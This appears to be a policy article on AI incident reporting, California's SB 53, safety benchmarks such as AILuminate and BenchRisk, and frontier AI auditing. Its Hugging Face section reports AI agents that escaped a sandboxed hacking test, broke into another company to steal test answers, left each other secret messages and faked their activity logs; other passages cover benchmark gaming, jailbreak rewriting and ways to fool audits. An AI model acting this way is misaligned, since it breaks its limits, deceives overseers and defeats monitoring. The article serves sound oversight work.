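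McGregor doesn't think companies are ignoring the problem. Many collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He is working with the organisation Arcadia Impact on how to do this.

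The advice is realistic, and it might make one company's products safer. But it abandons his reason for building the database, which was to let companies learn from each other's failures. Even the company's own engineers may not be able to learn what went wrong from an engineering requirement that has been through the legal department.

McGregor's explanation for governments is political. They have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps everyone. But data on harm helps people sue powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission fought hard for its authority to collect and publish such data on ordinary products, and people still contest that authority. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the scope once they have the staff and systems.

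Governments that start by counting security incidents may never count other AI harms. Their figures would leave out the invented citations, the families wrongly accused in the Dutch benefits scandal and most of the scams and political deepfakes that fill the AIID's recent entries. Legislators could easily conclude from such an official count that AI harm comes mainly from hacking. McGregor insists on the label to prevent this kind of confusion, but the other harms would still be missing from the count.

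### Liability as incentive and obstacle

Only months earlier, McGregor had been much keener on lawsuits. In late 2025, the host of Into AI Safety told him that "meaningful liability" would make companies do proper safety testing. McGregor agreed, calling liability "among the most powerful forces in the universe". He criticised Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, as an example of lawmakers removing a pressure the market would have responded to. He was also pleased that insurers had begun excluding AI from their policies, because this pushes the risk back onto the organisations that make the decisions.

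The two positions are partly compatible. Because liability can make a company pay for harm it causes, it gives the company a reason to prevent harm but also a reason not to record evidence of it. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how likely the harm is to become public anyway. A company whose car hits someone can't hide the crash and may as well study it, while a company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice in private conversations may prefer not to record how often that happens.

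They are harder to reconcile where the June note calls for a blameless safety culture, in which the first failure is "an opportunity to learn, not an occasion for punishment", because a jury that awards damages assigns blame. One solution would be to keep liability for the harm but bar the use of safety reports as evidence. US law does something like this in aviation, where nobody can use the safety board's accident reports in a suit for damages. McGregor doesn't propose such a rule for AI in the note, though it would fit both of his positions better than sending incident records through the legal department. It would put injured people at a disadvantage, since they often depend on the company's own records to prove their case.

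### The Hugging Face break-in

A few weeks after McGregor's note, a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, provided an unusually good test of the reporting laws. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models.

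OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software weakness, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

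Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained in July why it might not. The law has four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions that must all hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
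- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which in this law means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had wanted to see hacking inside the test, not an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August the research non-profit METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the case for deception is now much stronger than when Snow spoke. The third condition is still the hardest to meet. It also requires knowing how much the risk had increased before any investigation, though a state would want a report partly to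 find that out.

Even if a report had been mandatory, the state would have learned little from it, because SB 53 requires not much more than a date and a short summary. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws have the same gap. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law sets no minimum standard for such assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them less thoroughly.

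The case partly supports McGregor's advice to governments. SB 53 focuses mainly on injury and damage. A law about security incidents could have covered this case because an AI system had gained unauthorised access to someone else's computers, without anyone having to predict a catastrophe. The case gives less support to his view of companies. OpenAI published an account despite having no legal duty to do so and facing obvious legal risk, and by September California's attorney general had announced an investigation. However, Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI couldn't have kept all of it secret.

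OpenAI was less forthcoming where there was no such announcement. Its agents had also hijacked a German wiki in May, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, then reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The AIID had fewer than 2,000 incidents at the time. The two numbers measure different things, and many of the companies' cases may be trivial, but the companies can evidently log failures in large numbers when they want to, and very few of those failures are in the public record.

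### Proposals for wider reporting

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents as one of the things California needs to do.

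The European Union's AI Act also requires some reporting, but McGregor says that, like SB 53, it covers only the most serious cases. He also says nobody has yet built the systems to collect and share such data at scale. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. American officials could therefore learn about an American company's failures from European authorities.

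The federal bill closest to McGregor's approach is H.R. 9333, which three members of Congress from both parties introduced in June 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with a national database. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety or security, and requires neither malicious intent nor harm. The invented citations would count, and so would some failures that a developer had left out of its model card, because the policy can be implicit. This reduces developers' incentive to promise less in their model cards.

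The bill is more cautious about incidents. NIST would only bring people together to consider a voluntary process, keep security incidents separate from safety incidents, and assess whether tracking incidents is worth the cost. It would report to Congress within three years. McGregor welcomed starting with a voluntary process. The House Science Committee has passed the bill as part of a package.

A voluntary programme would probably not have revealed the German case any sooner, but Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act might have. It would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, which PYMNTS reports include models attempting to evade human oversight. On most readings, that category would also cover the Hugging Face agents, without anyone having to show that they had injured a person or made a catastrophe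 more likely.

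## Benchmarks and audits as evidence of safety

Incident and flaw reports are of limited help to someone who must quickly decide whether to put a chatbot in front of customers, and that person will probably look at test scores. MLCommons, the industry body where McGregor leads a group on benchmarks for AI agents, has built a safety benchmark for such decisions and released an early version, v0.5, in 2024. While working on it, the developers kept finding ways the results could give people a false sense of safety, so they started a list of these problems and possible fixes. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the successor, AILuminate v1.0, which *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

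### How AILuminate produces a grade

AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crimes, self-harm, privacy, hate, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections. MLCommons paid three suppliers to write prompts meant to elicit harmful responses from a chatbot in these categories. Half of the 24,000 prompts are for developers to practise on and half are for official grading, with 1,000 per category in each half. Some imitate a naive user who asks directly for something dangerous, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and, for instance, claims to be a safety researcher.

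The chatbot answers the official prompts, and an automated judge decides whether each answer breaks the rules. The judge is a group of language models. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer with a copy of the judge could use it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a safe system.

The score S is the percentage of answers that break the rules. Most grades depend on the ratio S/S_ref, where S_ref is the score of a reference system. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. The grades are:

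- Excellent: S is at most 0.1 per cent.
- Very Good: the ratio is at most 0.5.
- Good: the ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5.
- Fair: the ratio is at least 1.5 but below 3.
- Poor: the ratio is 3 or more.

Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 2 per cent of its answers. A system at 0.8 per cent then gets Very Good (0.8/2 = 0.4), and a system at 5 per cent gets Fair (5/2 = 2.5). A grade of Good therefore means only that a system does about as well as a good small open model, and an unchanged system can drop a grade as small models improve. Only Excellent has a fixed standard, which allows 12 bad answers in 12,000. No system had met it when the paper came out.

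The grades are also less precise than they look. MLCommons tuned the judge to miss as few bad answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. The same bias affects the reference system's results, so it partly cancels out in the ratio, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can still span several grades.

Version 1.0 also tested only single prompts in English, none of them written by expert attackers. In a side study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval rewrote prompts automatically and raised their success rate from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. For specialised advice, the rules require a disclaimer but not an accurate answer. A chatbot could invent case law, as ChatGPT and Bard did in incidents 541 and 623, and still pass by telling the user to consult a lawyer.

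The AILuminate paper has 22 main authors, including McGregor, listed mostly in random order, so his position does not show how much he contributed. His clearest contribution is an appendix that lists possible failures of the benchmark and records which fixes MLCommons adopted. The appendix is an early version of his later project, BenchRisk. His current work on agents will need a different kind of test from AILuminate v1.0, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

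### "Drunk on progress"

McGregor's main complaint about AI testing is that developers train towards the tests until the tests stop measuring anything. On Into AI Safety, he said that the field had "so thoroughly destroyed any notion of measurement" while making its systems more powerful. "We're drunk on progress," he said, explaining that everyone has read in the first chapter of a textbook that they shouldn't train towards the tests, but they carry on because the systems keep getting better.

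McGregor thinks the textbook precaution of testing a model on data kept out of training is no longer enough. Developers of large models collect so much training data that it may include the test questions. Even when it doesn't, the held-out questions usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good score on them doesn't show that the system can cope with users and situations the developer never sampled. He wants benchmarks that are either hard to optimise for or regularly updated with new questions.

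He compares the situation to psychology's replication crisis, when researchers repeated well-known experiments and often could not find the original effect. The comparison is loose, because an effect that fails to replicate may never have existed, whereas a model that has trained on a test would get its high score again. But that score no longer predicts how the model will do elsewhere.

One of the clearer cases is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. One version has a secret test set for competitions. The organisers ran about 10,000 evaluations on it over four years and now suspect that entrants have fitted their systems to it. This could happen without entrants seeing the puzzles, because each score gave them a little information about which changes worked.

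### How BenchRisk scores a benchmark

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, turned the old list of problems with v0.5 into BenchRisk, a benchmark for benchmarks. They worked through the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes, meaning ways in which a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real-world decision. They also collected 196 mitigations, which make a failure less likely or less serious. The failure modes fall under five dimensions:

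- Longevity: whether the scores will keep their meaning once developers have had time to optimise for them.
- Correctness: whether something biases the scores, such as prompts written by one of the models under test.
- Comprehensiveness: whether the prompts cover the uses that the benchmark claims to cover.
- Consistency: whether the scores vary too much to be useful.
- Intelligibility: whether users will understand what the scores mean.

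Each failure mode has a severity s between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and its risk is severity times likelihood. If a mitigation cuts severity by a fraction a and likelihood by a fraction b, the remaining risk is s(1 − a)(1 − b). The benchmark is credited with the reduction in risk. The effects of mitigations multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter.

For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them adjust a system until it passes. This problem has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7 and leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. It earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has no such restriction and earns no points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each dimension and rescales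 them so that 100 means a benchmark removes all the known risk.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI (secret test set) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 | 44 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 | 4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 | 0 |
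| MLCommons v0.5 | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 | 41 | 21 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 | 0 |

A benchmark's minimum score matters because one serious weakness can be enough to mislead a user. Benchmarks are usually weakest on longevity. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less on it, mostly because academics made them and published the questions so that others could repeat the work.

### How far to trust the scores

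The severities and the effects of the mitigations are expert guesses. McGregor and colleagues reply that risk management normally works this way, and they let anyone propose changes. The method also treats mitigations as independent, so it may give too much credit to two that address the same part of a problem.

Five of the co-authors separately went through all 196 mitigations for BBQ to see whether different people would score a benchmark alike. They all agreed on 117, one person dissented on 33, and two dissented on 46, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53. This statistic measures agreement among several raters as (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is how often two raters agree on average and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Here P is 0.79 and the kappa implies a Pₑ of about 0.56, so the raters achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance.

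That is moderate agreement among people who knew the method well. It concerns only whether BBQ had adopted each mitigation, so it is not evidence that the severities are right. McGregor and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to reviewers' mistakes and subjective questions, and expect less disagreement when a benchmark's own makers do the scoring. For the published scores, a second reviewer checked the first one's work, and the two discussed their differences until they agreed.

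Another problem is that people behind BenchRisk also helped to make AILuminate, BBQ and v0.5, three of the benchmarks it scores. AILuminate came top by 13 points, but its developers had spent months fixing the problems that became BenchRisk's first entries, so its good score is unsurprising. McGregor and colleagues admit that their method probably favours the benchmarks they examined first, because they spent longer listing those benchmarks' failure modes and mitigations. They also see a bias in the other direction, because they may have missed failure modes of later benchmarks, and an early benchmark gets no credit for a design that rules out an unlisted failure. Being examined early did not guarantee a good score, since v0.5 was examined first and scored low. Still, the rise from 41 to 74 mainly shows that MLCommons fixed many of the problems on its own list.

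BenchRisk will accept scores that benchmark makers give themselves, without asking for evidence. McGregor and colleagues argue that a paper by the same people would be no better evidence than their direct statement. On Into AI Safety, McGregor added that makers risk legal liability if people rely on their claims. Accepting self-assigned scores is a reasonable way to start a voluntary scheme, but it fits oddly with his work on audits, which starts from the idea that companies should not judge their own work.

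AILuminate scores well on longevity partly because outsiders can't see the official prompts or the judge, but this secrecy also prevents them from repeating the grading or measuring the judge's errors. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request. McGregor and colleagues accept the trade-off, and say that benchmarks for research should stay open while those for real-world decisions should be more private.

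There is little evidence yet that a high BenchRisk score makes a benchmark last. The paper compares seven benchmarks that reported a human score. Systems improved slowly on the secret ARC-AGI test between 2019 and mid-2024 and faster on the others, but McGregor and colleagues say the sample is far too small to support conclusions. Fast improvement can also be genuine, since models became much more capable over those years.

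### What an audit would examine

Even a perfect benchmark would only measure the system tested. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test with some safeguards off, and a good grade for ChatGPT would not have revealed that danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that outside auditors examine whole companies. McGregor is one of the paper's 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it.

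They describe several ways to draw the wrong conclusion from a correct test. A company may submit its safest product for testing while using a riskier model internally. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in smaller steps when it runs as part of an agent. Anyone who steals the model can run it without the safeguards that the testers approved.

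The auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how that hardware is used, and how the company makes decisions about safety. The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list of risks with the latest 300 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve the most advanced general-purpose AI, such as Waymo crashes, and those that did not cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine learning book.

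They propose four levels of assurance, with very uncertain costs:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Deeper access, internal records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
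| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 audits soon for the leading developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the earliest level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026. They think level 4 would be strict enough to verify compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China.

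### Markets, regulators and insurers

McGregor divides work on AI safety into a market route and a regulatory route. The market route requires safety to help a company sell something, but he said on Into AI Safety that buyers can't tell which companies are safer. A company might have a team that blocks every new jailbreak within a week, but without reliable measurements it can't use this to win customers, so it has little reason to pay for the team. The regulatory route is for cases where harm is profitable, as with addictive drugs. He places himself between the two and thinks audits serve both, since investors rely on them in finance and governments could rely on them for dangers such as large-scale hacking.

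Insurers that still cover AI could create market pressure for audits. They need to know how risky a model is, and could charge less to businesses that use an audited one. Those businesses would then press developers to accept audits. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Some developers also sell almost nothing, so customers and insurers can't pressure them. The paper therefore suggests that governments buy AI for areas such as health and defence only from audited companies, and possibly make audits compulsory.

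AVERI, the non-profit where McGregor is lead research engineer, promotes this plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, announced AVERI in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote, "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly", but said that AVERI planned pilot audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a news item on the launch, says AVERI helps to set standards and does not perform audits itself.

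### Access, independence and money

Auditors can only check what a company lets them see. Companies worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest secure rooms, monitored devices and software that lets auditors run tests without copying the model. One such system had worked only on small models not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and say so in the report.

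Companies also mostly choose who assesses them. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, but these tests were voluntary. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objected that safety claims "rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, which is a slight overstatement given the government tests.

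Payment makes this worse, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, but there are so few leading AI developers that a specialist auditor could hardly keep each client below that share. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and at level 3 they would bar any payment by the audited company.

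AVERI avoids this by relying on donations, but some of the $7.5 million it raised came from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but AVERI should name them because it is helping to write the standards for their employers.

McGregor thinks liability can keep for-profit auditors honest. On Into AI Safety he pointed to Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud also destroyed its auditor, as a reason for financial auditors to stay honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious, because audit firms are small compared with the harm a leading AI system might do, and the threat of lawsuits could drive them away from the riskiest systems. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted standards. This is compatible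 with McGregor's view if careless auditors remain liable, but someone must set the standards and inspect the auditors' work. The paper recommends a non-profit body for this, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with standards that the government approves.

Leading AI companies have already agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had asked in November who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer. The agreement could create the demand for audits that McGregor hoped would come from the market. How much the audits reveal will depend mostly on access, because an auditor at level 1 still has to take most of what the company says on trust.
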